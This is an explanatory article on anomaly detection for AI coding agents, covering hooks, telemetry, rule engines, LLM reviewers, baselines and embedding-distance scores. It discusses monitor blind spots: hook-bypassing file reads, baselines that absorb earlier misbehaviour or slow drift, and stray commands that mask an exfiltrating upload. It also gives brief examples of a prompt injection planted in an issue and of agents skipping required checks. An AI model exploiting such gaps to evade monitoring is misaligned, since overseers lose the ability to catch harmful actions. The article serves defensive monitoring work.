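# Anomaly detection for unusual actions by deployed AI coding agents

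## What coding agents do and what an anomaly detector looks for

Anomaly detection is a way to monitor AI coding agents. An operator records what the agents on its machines normally do, and a program compares each new action with that record and raises an alert when the action differs greatly from it. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers have used it to look for intruders since the 1980s.

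A coding agent connects a large language model to tools on a computer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a shell command (a line of text that makes the operating system start a program). The agent software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then requests another tool or gives a final reply. Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way. They usually run with the permissions of the person who started them, so they can read, change or delete nearly anything that person can.

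An action is one step that an agent takes outside its own text, such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to a network service. A session is the ordered record of the actions and their results in one agent run on a task. Research papers often call it a trajectory or a trace. The baseline is the record or model of normal behaviour against which a detector compares a new action. The detector computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the action is from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

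### One session and its records

Suppose the export function in a small web shop crashes when a customer has no surname, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the bug report, or issue. It searches the code for the export function, edits one file, runs the project's tests and saves the change to the project's history with a commit. These five actions leave traces in several places.

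| Step | Hook, before the action | Agent telemetry | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Name of the issue tool and its arguments | Length of the user's prompt; duration and size of the result | An outgoing network connection |
| Search the code | Search pattern | Tool name, success, duration | Reads of many files |
| Edit a file | Full path, old text and new text | Accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision | A write to one file |
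| Run the tests | Text of the command | Success, duration; command text only with detailed logging | A new process for the shell and for each program that the tests start |
| Commit | Text of the command | Commit identifier, only with detailed logging | A git process and writes to the project's history |

A hook is a small program that the agent software runs at a fixed point in its loop. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code describes a PreToolUse hook, which runs after the model writes a tool request and before the tool acts. It receives the tool's name and arguments in a structured form and can block the action. But when a developer mentions a file in the prompt with an @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the contents without a tool call, so the hook never runs and a baseline built from hook records will lack those reads.

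Telemetry is the stream of measurements that the agent software exports to an operator's own servers. Anthropic divides it into counters, log events and traces, of which the log events are the closest to a list of actions. Claude Code logs a permission decision for each tool call and, if the call goes ahead, a result. By default it leaves out the text of prompts and commands. Without detailed logging, an operator can see that the agent ran a shell command for eleven seconds and that it succeeded, but not which command it was. A detector that compares commands by their wording cannot work with these default logs. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, each tool call has the same identifier in the telemetry and in the hook's input, so an operator can join the two records.

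Some organisations also route traffic between the agent and the model through their own gateway, a server that can log every request and response. The response contains the action the model proposes, and the next request contains the result the agent software reports. A gateway log therefore contains much of the conversation around an action, which the other sources mostly lack, but it doesn't record what the machine did between the proposal and the reported result.

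For that, an operator has to monitor the operating system. Hernández and Lo Prete, of the security company Sysdig, did this with all three agents above. In one session described in their *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026), the agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds and the developer got a single reply. The operating system recorded 64 execve events, each of which is a request to start a program. These events carry no label that ties them to an agent. Gemini CLI, for example, runs under the same Node interpreter as much other software, so the detector has to use installation paths and parent processes to work out which events belong to it.

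The events also don't show the purpose of an action. Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* gives the example of curl, a program that fetches or sends data over the network. It says that, at the process level, a request that leaks passwords is identical to one that downloads documentation. Zenity sells monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in making this claim. "Identical" is also too strong where the monitoring tool records the destination address, though the address alone doesn't show whether the user wanted the transfer.

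### Three ways to judge an action

The oldest and simplest way to evaluate a record of an agent's actions is to check it against rules that list forbidden actions. On 12 May 2026 the team behind Falco, an open-source tool for spotting dangerous behaviour on running systems, introduced Prempti, an experimental project that applies Falco's rules to coding agents. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), to which Falco belongs, a hook catches each tool call before it runs and passes it to Falco's rule engine, which checks it against the operator's conditions and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask the user. The default rules cover six areas, and include denying access to the places where passwords and keys are usually stored and requiring the user's approval before the agent touches a file outside the project directory.

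One sample rule denies any shell command containing "| bash", "| sh" or one of a few similar strings, because this pattern feeds text, often just downloaded, to an interpreter that executes it. A developer can read such a rule in a minute and predict its result every time. The rule matches text literally, so it would stop an agent that only wanted to search the documentation for "| bash", and it does nothing about dangers its author did not write down. Prempti also evaluates actions only as the agent declares them. If an agent compiles and runs a program, the rules apply to those two commands but not to anything the program then does.

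A model can replace the rule. Developers either train it on examples of bad behaviour or tell it in plain language what to look for. A language model that reads and judges an action or a session is called an LLM reviewer (or, in some papers, a judge or monitor). In Claude Code, a developer can write a hook that sends a question to a Claude model and acts on its answer, and auto mode has a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls. When the classifier blocks a call, the telemetry can include the built-in rule behind the decision, such as the rule against data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it should not go). An LLM reviewer can handle wordings that no rule covers, but each verdict requires a model call, which can fail. Claude Code denies the action when the request to the classifier times out, so an analyst who counts denials will include some actions that the classifier never judged.

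An anomaly detector measures how far an action is from the baseline, without using any description of bad behaviour. Many detectors turn each command into an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. If the web shop's agents have run the tests and committed in nearly every one of 500 earlier sessions, both steps of the bug fix will score low. A command that uploads the customer table to an unfamiliar server will probably score high, even though the detector has no rule marking customer tables as sensitive. The method can therefore catch actions that no one thought to forbid, but a high score doesn't show whether an action matters.

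In practice the approaches overlap. CNCF recommends running Prempti in log-only mode for a few sessions, so that the operator can learn what the agent accesses and adjust the rules before they block anything. The operator is then using the logs as an informal baseline and detecting unusual actions by hand.

### Unusual, unauthorised, mistaken and harmful

The meaning of an alert depends on whether the action is unusual, unauthorised, mistaken or harmful, and these properties are easy to confuse. An action is unusual when it lies far from the baseline. It is unauthorised when neither the user nor the owner of the machine and its data has permitted it. It is mistaken when it rests on a false assumption or fails to serve the task, and harmful when it causes someone to lose something, such as data, money, a secret or a working service. This ambiguity is an old one in computer security. Vaccaro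 wrote in *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that an event that departs from routine operation may indicate an intruder, a serious human error or malice by a legitimate user.

The shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build` deletes the directory /tmp/build and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Such a directory normally holds files that were generated from source code and can be generated again. Here is the same command in six invented tasks.

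| Task and circumstances | Unusual | Unauthorised | Mistaken | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rebuild from scratch." Agents in this project clear the directory every day. | no | no | no | no |
| "Free some disk space, build files can go." No agent here has ever deleted a directory. | yes | no | no | no |
| "Find out why the build fails, but delete nothing." Agents here clear the directory daily; the deletion does reveal the cause. | no | yes | no | no |
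| "Fix the failing test." Agents here clear the directory daily and may do so; old build files were not the cause. | no | no | yes | no |
| "Rebuild from scratch." Agents here clear the directory daily; this time a colleague has left the only copy of a week's measurements in it. | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Fix this issue." An attacker has planted the command in the issue's text; no agent here has ever deleted a directory, and this one holds the only copy of some data. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

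The four properties occur together in the last row, the case people tend to have in mind when they propose anomaly detection, but they don't have to. Anthropic's hook reference includes a sample script that denies any command containing `rm -rf`. This script would block all six deletions, including the two rebuilds that the user asked for. An anomaly detector that scores the text of the command would raise an alert in the second and last rows, where the project's history contains nothing similar, but would not raise one when the measurements were deleted.

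The rows differ in facts that the command doesn't show, such as what the user said, what the directory held, and where the instruction came from. An LLM reviewer with the whole session could find the words "delete nothing", but it could find the colleague's measurements only if the agent had listed the directory first.

### From user profiles to a "sense of self"

Dorothy Denning described the general scheme in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system keeps a historical profile of each user, compares every new entry in the computer's audit log with the matching profile, updates the profile as needed and reports anomalies. For example, if an accountant has only ever opened spreadsheets and one night someone uses the accountant's login to copy system files, the system reports it. The design does not depend on a particular type of computer or attack.

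Nine years later, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) studied programs rather than users in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They distinguished misuse detection, which searches for known patterns of intrusion, from anomaly detection, which assumes only that an intrusion will look different from normal operation. They borrowed the idea of "self" from the immune system and gave a very simple definition of it for a running program, based on its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, reserve memory and so on. They ignored the calls' arguments and used only their order over short stretches.

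Their worked example starts from a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the method records which calls follow it one, two and three places later. The resulting table of pairs is the baseline. In a new run, the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four of the new run's pairs are not in the table; for example, open never comes two places after read in the normal run. A run of length *L* with a look-ahead of *k* places has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs to check, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. Four mismatches out of 18 give a score of 22%.

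The researchers then built a baseline for sendmail, a widely used mail program, from 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, about 1,500 pairs were enough to describe it. They compared successful attacks, failed attacks and one non-malicious fault against that baseline. With windows of eleven calls, a successful attack through a command-line option scored 5.2%, and four runs of an attack through the system log scored between 1.7% and 5.3%. Another successful attack, which abused an old mail alias, scored only 0.3%. The fault was a forwarding loop, a misconfiguration in which two mail accounts repeatedly send each other the same message. It scored 2.3%, well above the alias attack.

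Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss intruders who cause only normal sequences of calls, or who log in with someone else's password. They said it worked as well as it did because the code of most programs does not change, so the calls come in much the same local order every time. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji recorded normal behaviour from live use as well as from artificial tests.

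Coding agents don't fit that explanation well, because what an agent does depends more on its prompt than on its code, and the prompt changes with every task. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents resemble interactive users more than conventional programs, which makes them more like Denning's accountant than like sendmail. For their own product, they wrote rules about what should not happen, and they call profiles of normal agent behaviour promising but an open problem.

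### Measuring a detector

The 1996 experiments reported mismatch scores and left the threshold open. Anyone who wants alerts has to choose one, and the choice trades missed cases against false alarms. Take 1,000 invented actions, 20 of them harmful, and a detector with a fixed threshold:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

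The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alert, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that raise an alert, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alerts raised by harmful actions, 15 out of 64, or about 23%. More than three in four alerts are false, even with a 5% false positive rate, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. In real use, harmful actions are likely to be far rarer than the 2% here.

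F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which lies closer to the smaller of the two. For this detector, F1 is 0.36. Accuracy, the share of all actions that the detector classifies correctly, would be a poor substitute because a detector that never raised an alert would score 98%.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one. The 20 harmful and 980 harmless actions form 19,600 such pairs, and if the harmful action has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUC is 0.9. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator would face per day.

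All of these measures also depend on what the testers count as a positive case. For the detector that flagged two of the six deletions above, precision and recall are both one half if the testers count harmful deletions. If they count mistaken deletions, recall falls to one third. If they count unusual deletions, precision and recall are both perfect.

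## How a baseline of normal agent behaviour is built

The detector that flagged two of the six deletions of /tmp/build used a separate history for each project. If the operator had pooled all six histories, deleting that directory would have looked common, and the detector would probably have flagged none of the deletions. The baseline therefore determines much of what counts as unusual, before anyone chooses a scoring formula. An operator has to decide whose behaviour to record, how far back to go and which features of each action to count.

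### Whose behaviour

*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a page of security guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. Agents with different jobs behave very differently, so a threshold that suits an agent answering questions from documents will produce false alarms or missed detections on one that writes code. A baseline for a single agent is sensitive to new behaviour, such as the first database query from an agent that has only ever edited documentation. But it is also built from little data, and an agent with ten past sessions will do something for the first time in nearly every new one.

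It is also often unclear what counts as one agent. A coding agent may exist for a single job and have no history of its own. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor Salt Labs could consistently trace an agent's path from instruction to outcome.

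An operator can group sessions by something longer-lasting, such as the developer who starts them. This keeps one person's projects and habits together, but the agent usually runs under that person's account, so the logs may mix the agent's actions with the developer's. In a survey commissioned by the vendor Aembit and cited by ITPro, 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. In a mixed baseline, a developer's occasional login to the live database makes the same login by the agent look normal. Mixing also causes false alarms. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security chief at the monitoring vendor Exabeam, points out that agents may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds, which would be odd for a person.

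Grouping sessions by repository is useful because a project's test command, build tools and directory layout recur across sessions, whoever starts the agent. But a new repository has no history, and past sessions are little guide to what an agent should do when a task takes it outside the project.

The broadest baseline pools all agents of the same kind, which gives the operator plenty of data from the first day but also widens the range of behaviour that counts as normal. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that fixed the same bug. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 took 10 steps with no failures. OpenCode, another coding agent, took 49 steps with the model GLM-5 and had to recover from repeated failures. A baseline broad enough to accept both would let the Claude Code agent take nearly forty extra steps without an alert.

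### Over what period

A baseline built from a short period of activity adapts quickly to changes but leaves out rare work. If a team publishes a release once a quarter, a detector with a 30-day window will treat every release as the first. Human users cause the same problem. Help Net Security cites a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year.

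A baseline built from a long period of activity includes habits that the team has since dropped. If the agents stopped using an old deployment server in March, a year-long baseline will still treat a connection to it in October as normal. A year is also likely to span several versions of the model behind a coding agent, so the baseline mixes the behaviour of different agents, some of which no longer run.

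The operator can also measure the period in runs instead of days. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running each class of scenario repeatedly and using the spread of the results as the range of normal variation. This separates variation in the agent from variation in its tasks, which the operator can't do with live logs. However, the runs cost money, and the scenarios may not resemble real work. The test messages that Forrest and colleagues sent through sendmail served the same purpose.

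### What to count

For a coding agent, AWS suggests tracking the rate of commits and the commands executed, alongside general measures such as error rate and the volume of data accessed. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a defence that uses more specific features to protect agents that connect to outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol. It compares a server's later behaviour with an earlier window and records any changes that appear on a fixed list, including new domains, file writes, new processes and reads of sensitive files. The LLM reviewer that scores these changes is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious, since a new domain can be harmless.

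Suppose the web shop's agent uploads the customer table to an unfamiliar server with one shell command. A baseline of tool names wouldn't flag the upload, because the agent uses the shell in every session. A baseline of hourly rates wouldn't flag it either. A baseline of network hosts would flag it immediately, and a baseline of command text probably would too. If the agent instead deleted the table from the shop's own database, the host baseline wouldn't flag the deletion.

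The more specific a feature is, the more often harmless actions look new. Commands contain file names, search terms and commit messages, so their exact text seldom repeats, and detectors that use it need a way to measure how similar two commands are. The hosts an agent contacts repeat more often, because most sessions use the same model provider, code host and package registry. But an agent that looks up documentation on the web will reach new sites every week.

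Rates and proportions are the most compact record. One way to compare proportions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the framework MI9 applies to agents' tool use, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) over all categories. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If an agent's actions are normally 50% reads, 30% edits and 20% tests, and a new batch has 50% reads, 10% edits and 40% tests, the divergence is about 0.06. If the agent reads a private key in place of a source file, the divergence doesn't change, because both actions count as reads.

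### Rare across the fleet, routine on one machine

An operator can combine a broad baseline with a narrow one. *SCADE* (2024) describes a detector that does this, which handled logs from 18 million nodes in Microsoft's Azure data centres. The detector is meant to find attackers who misuse legitimate administration tools, and the paper does not discuss coding agents. The method is still easy to apply to agents because it needs only command logs and no labelled attacks.

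The detector takes each record of a new process and joins the command with details such as the user and the parent process. It splits the result into single tokens and pairs of tokens. A pair can be rare even when both parts are common, as when a familiar user appears on a familiar machine that this user has never touched. Two formulas then score how rare the tokens are across the fleet. One is BM25, which search engines use to rank documents. Its rarity term, in a common version, is

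ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)),

where *N* is the number of logged commands and *n* the number that contain the token. For large numbers this is close to ln(*N*/*n*). BM25 multiplies the term by a factor for how often the token occurs in the command, corrected for the command's length, and adds up the results. The other formula, log entropy, also gives more weight to rare tokens.

The detector recalculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the last two days of logs. A score more than two standard deviations from the mean counts as a high-severity anomaly, and one between 1.5 and 2 as medium. Anomalies of both levels go to a local check, which collects five days of daily counts: how often the flagged command ran on this machine, how many machines ran it, and how active the machine and the user were. An Isolation Forest then checks these counts for outliers. It repeatedly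 splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

Suppose a fleet logs 1,000,000 commands in two days. One machine tests firmware and runs a program called flash-board 40 times a day, so the token flash-board appears in 80 commands and has a rarity of ln(1,000,000/80), or about 9.4. The token git appears in 200,000 commands and has a rarity of only 1.6. If scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, then, ignoring the other tokens, the flash-board command is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the global layer flags it. The local check finds 40 runs a day on this machine for each of the last five days and classifies the command as a "benign positive", rare in the fleet but normal on this machine. If the same command then runs on a laptop in the accounts department, its global score hardly changes, but the laptop's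 history contains no earlier run, so the detector raises an alert.

For coding agents, the repository or the developer could take the place of the machine. The operator would still have to choose the history period carefully. The designers introduce the local check with the example of a harmless test command that an administrator schedules once a year. A five-day history can't contain last year's run, so it isn't obvious how the local check could clear the command.

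The evidence for the method is thin. A red team (security staff who imitate attackers) ran attacks on test machines, and the designers report that the detector identified them with a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 100%. They don't give the number of attacks or alerts, and they give 98% as the signal-to-noise ratio in one place and as the true positive rate in another. Readers can't calculate precision or recall from these figures. The designers also justify the threshold by the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about averages of many values and doesn't make individual scores follow a bell curve. Even if the scores did follow one, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the local check would have to sort out about 23,000 of every million harmless commands.

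### How stable is "normal" for a coding agent?

A baseline is useful only if the agent keeps behaving in much the same way. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) provides extensive evidence on this, though its purpose is to compare agents, not to build a detector. It analyses 143,209 sessions from SWE-rebench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from public repositories. The sessions cover 860 Python tasks from 413 repositories and 111 tasks in five languages, and they come from 125 agent configurations with 117 models. A configuration is a model with its settings and its harness, the agent software that supplies the tools.

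Harnesses record actions in different formats, so the researchers wrote a rule-based program that sorts every tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading, changing a file or running tests. To check the program, they had six language models label 500 actions and accepted a label when at least five agreed. The program matched the accepted label for the main category in 82.4% of cases. The researchers deliberately included many rare kinds of action in the sample, so the error rate in ordinary sessions may differ.

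One study compared 60 pairs of agent configurations that shared a harness but used different models, and whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. It compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent on exploration and the number of test runs. In 96.7% of the pairs, at least three measures differed by more than the statistical uncertainty. As a control, repeated runs of a single configuration were split into random halves, and at least three measures differed in only 0.78% of those splits. Two models can therefore be about equally good at fixing bugs and still need separate baselines, while the behaviour of one unchanged configuration stays fairly steady on average.

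The researchers also tested whether a configuration can be recognised from its behaviour. They computed a profile of eight features for each of 111 configurations on half of the repositories, then looked for the most similar profile among those computed on the other half. The most similar profile belonged to the same configuration in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% expected by chance. Part of this result may be due to differences in tasks, since not all configurations had worked on the same ones.

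These results support using a separate baseline for each configuration, but they are averages over many sessions. A detector has to classify a single session or command, and Badertdinov and Golubev cite earlier work in which repeated runs on the same issue differed substantially. All of their sessions also come from a benchmark of well-defined issues. An agent's actions will be much less regular when a developer asks for a bug fix in the morning and a server migration in the afternoon.

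### What breaks a baseline

A new task is the most common reason for an agent's normal behaviour to depart from its baseline. If the web shop's developer asks for a database migration after months of bug fixes, the agent will run unfamiliar tools and edit unfamiliar files to do what was asked. A change of programming language can have a similar effect. When Badertdinov and Golubev matched 16 configurations across languages, they identified the right one in 90.3% of cases overall but only 56.3% in the worst split of the languages. An operator could keep a separate baseline for each type of task, but each would then be built from less data.

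A change to the agent itself can be harder to notice, because the tasks stay the same. The figures below come from the same study and cover the same 110 Python tasks. In the generic harness, the model works mainly through shell commands. The command `sed -n` prints a chosen range of lines from a file.

| Change | Actions per session | Share of actions that read files | Share of reads that use `sed -n` |
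|---|---|---|---|
| New model version: Opus 4.6 to 4.7, generic harness | 47.2 → 42.8 | 32.3% → 28.4% | 6.9% → 58.8% |
| New harness: generic to Claude Code, Opus 4.8 at high effort | 33.2 → 39.8 | 25.8% → 23.9% | 61.0% → 2.8% |
| More reasoning: lowest to highest effort tested, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 31.3 → 54.4 | 23.2% → 25.2% | 3.6% → 2.4% |

The share of actions that read files changes by no more than four percentage points in any row. The text of the read commands changes almost completely with the model version or the harness, and raising the reasoning effort increases the number of actions by about three quarters. A model update is therefore likely to break a baseline built on command text while hardly affecting one built on action categories. A baseline built on the number of actions can fail when only the reasoning effort changes.

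Switching models can also cause changes that would worry a security team that didn't know about the switch. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the generic harness, made 72.1% of its recognised edits by running small Python programs that rewrite files. For Opus 5 the share was 7.7%. If a company switched from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, its detector would start picking up many short-lived programs modifying source code.

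Bad behaviour in the training period makes the detector raise fewer alerts. Real sessions are likely to contain some. *OpenClawBench* (2026) cites Wink, a study of coding agents in production that found naturally occurring misbehaviour, such as departures from the specification and failed tool calls. If agents skip a required check in half of the recorded sessions, the baseline will include skipping it as normal. In the Azure deployment, *SCADE* flagged two "certification dump" processes that someone had created for a test and left active for over a year. Any history of those machines from that year would contain the processes as routine activity, and *SCADE* does not explain what made them stand out.

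### Learning, refitting and alert-only mode

A detector without a baseline usually starts with a learning period, in which it records behaviour without flagging anything. AWS warns that anomaly detection without an established baseline produces too many false positives or misses real cases. The detector gives no protection during the learning period, which has to be long to include rare but harmless actions. Suppose agents have 50 different legitimate actions that each occur, independently, in 1% of sessions. After 100 sessions, the chance that a given action has appeared is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so about 18 of the 50 are still missing. After 300 sessions, two or three are missing, but the team may have installed a new model by then, which could make the baseline out of date.

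Refitting means rebuilding the baseline from recent data, either on a schedule or after a known change. It lets the detector recover from a model update without manual work, but it can also make a slow change for the worse look normal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) calls this reference contamination and demonstrates it in a 300-step simulation where an agent's tool use starts to shift gradually after step 50. With a rolling reference, the detector's score peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end, although the drift was still growing. With a fixed reference, the score kept rising but took until step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began, to cross its alert threshold. This is a single simulated run with a drift speed that its designers chose, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

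An operator can keep a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one and replace it only after someone has reviewed a model or harness update. This adds a second stream of alerts and requires the operator to know when the agent changed. It also doesn't help detect changes in a feature that neither baseline measures. In another scenario of the same simulation, agents passed work through longer and longer chains of delegation, and the rolling detector missed this because it counted only how often each tool was used.

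A detector in alert-only mode, such as Prempti in log-only mode, reports unusual actions without blocking them, which limits the damage from a poor baseline. AWS prefers automatic containment once an anomaly passes a severity threshold: software saves the agent's state, revokes its credentials and notifies the workflows that depend on it. AWS also wants more than one person to authorise the agent's return. If a model update had just made the baseline obsolete, this procedure could shut down agents for reading files in a new way. In alert-only mode they would keep working, but so would an agent that was doing harm. Just over half of the respondents in a survey reported by Help Net Security typically took at least four hours to investigate and repair a behavioural anomaly after detecting it, while a coding agent can take a new step every few seconds.

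### How well organisations think they can do it

Abnormal AI, which published the results of that survey in November 2026, sells behavioural monitoring and so benefits when customers worry about their baselines. The respondents were 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

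According to the company's press release, 46% of respondents consider themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining it. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, so few chose an answer in between. Roughly half said they maintain baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

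Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the same survey, 87% said that behavioural baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation, and about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. But non-human identities include service accounts, and an account that runs the same backup every night is far easier to predict than a coding agent. All of these figures are also self-assessments. Nobody tested the respondents' baselines, and an organisation that rates itself very effective may not have looked closely at its agents.

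Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents because they deployed them before putting security controls in place. She recommends listing the agents first and giving each one an owner responsible for defining its normal behaviour.

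## Scoring a command by its distance from past commands

If the web shop's agents have run `pytest tests/test_cart.py` a hundred times, running `pytest tests/test_export.py` is hardly new behaviour, even if that exact command has never appeared before. A detector can allow for this by comparing the embeddings of commands instead of their exact text. Security researchers developed the method for commands typed by people, and most of the evidence comes from such commands.

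### From the text of a command to an alert

The program first cleans the text. Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, had to separate commands from the prompts and program output in raw keystroke logs. Their software found a prompt by looking for $, # or > followed by one of 140 common commands. It then extracted the commands, masked numbers and removed lines that had produced errors. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, already had separate commands. They used a parser, which breaks a command into its name, options and arguments, to discard commands with invalid syntax. Because a parser accepts the typo `dcoker` as a valid command name, they also suggest dropping commands whose names very rarely occur.

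A coding agent's hook supplies the exact text of each command, so most of this work is unnecessary. Some of the filters would also be risky. Dropping rare names removes some of the commands an anomaly detector is supposed to find. Dropping failed commands hides an agent's attempt to read a file it has no permission to read. Masking numbers makes different numeric network addresses look the same.

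Next, the program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lin and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training data until the vocabulary reaches a set size, in their case 50,000. A common name such as `pytest` will probably become one token, while an unusual file name stays in several pieces.

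A neural network then computes a vector for each token based on that token and the ones around it. In both studies, the researchers trained the network by hiding some tokens in real commands and making it predict them. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a command's first word is missing, and the rest includes the web address of a script and the name of the interpreter bash. The missing word is probably `curl` or `wget`, since both download files. This training needs no labels, so the researchers could use millions of unreviewed commands. A simple way to get one embedding for the whole command is to average its token vectors, which have 768 numbers each in Lin and colleagues' model.

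The program compares the new embedding *x* with a stored embedding *y* by their cosine distance,

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*)/(‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

where *x* · *y* is the sum of the products of their coordinates and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. The simplest anomaly score is the distance to the nearest stored command.

To set a threshold, the operator scores normal commands that are not in the store and picks a high percentile of the scores. Suppose ten of 1,000 such held-out commands score above 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 would flag 1% of them, and about 1% of future harmless commands if the agents' work stays similar. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the 95th percentile for commands, so one harmless command in twenty raises an alert by design. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses the 90th percentile for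 whole agent runs. This method controls the false positive rate but does not measure recall, because the held-out sample contains no attacks.

The held-out commands must be kept out of the store because a stored command has a distance of zero from itself. Near copies cause a milder version of the same problem. An agent may run the same tests twenty times in one session, and if half of those runs are in the store and half in the held-out sample, the threshold will be too low. Holding out whole sessions, preferably later ones, is safer. Lin and colleagues trained on the first week of May 2022 and tested on the last three days of that month.

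An operator also can't reuse a threshold with a different embedding model. *CmdCaliper* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions that GTE-Large, a general text-embedding model, gives similarities between about 0.65 and 1. The model's cosine distances therefore stay below about 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 would never raise an alert.

When a new command scores above the threshold, the program raises an alert. If the alert includes the nearest past command, the person reading it can judge whether the comparison made sense.

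### An example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two-dimensional ones can be drawn as arrows on paper. The cosine distance between two arrows depends only on the angle between them. Suppose three past commands point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and the threshold is 0.05.

| New command | Nearest past command | Angle between them | Cosine distance | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
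| 13° | 10° | 3° | 0.0014 | no |
| 35° | 20° | 15° | 0.034 | no |
| 80° | 20° | 60° | 0.5 | yes |

The command at 13 degrees could be a test run with a new file name, and the one at 80 degrees could be an upload of the customer table. A cosine distance of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so this detector accepts every command between −18 and 38 degrees. For small angles, the distance grows with the square of the angle, so doubling the angle between the command at 13 degrees and its neighbour from 3 to 6 degrees would quadruple the distance.

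Suppose the baseline also contains one stray command at 78 degrees, perhaps from an agent that once did something it shouldn't have. The upload at 80 degrees is then only 2 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so its distance falls to 0.0006 and the detector raises no alert. The operator can guard against this by averaging the distances to several neighbours. With three neighbours, at 78, 20 and 10 degrees, the upload scores 0.39. The command at 13 degrees scores 0.011, so a threshold can still easily separate the two. This precaution would fail if an agent had done the same wrong thing three times.

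### What each score treats as normal

The average distance to the *k* nearest past commands is

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) ∑ *d*(*x*, *xᵢ*),

where the sum runs over those *k* commands. This score suits a history with many separate groups of commands, such as test runs, commits and package installations, because a new command only has to be close to one group. The groups can have any shape. However, the detector has to keep all the past embeddings and search them for every new command, and it applies the same threshold to a tight group of nearly identical commits as to a loose group of varied searches.

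The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored commands with their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

*s*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a command is from the mean of past commands, in units of the usual variation in that direction. It therefore works best when normal commands form a single elliptical cloud, even a very stretched one. The formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which doesn't exist unless there are more past commands than dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a small project may not have enough distinct commands. Operators can then ignore the correlations between coordinates or reduce the number of dimensions first.

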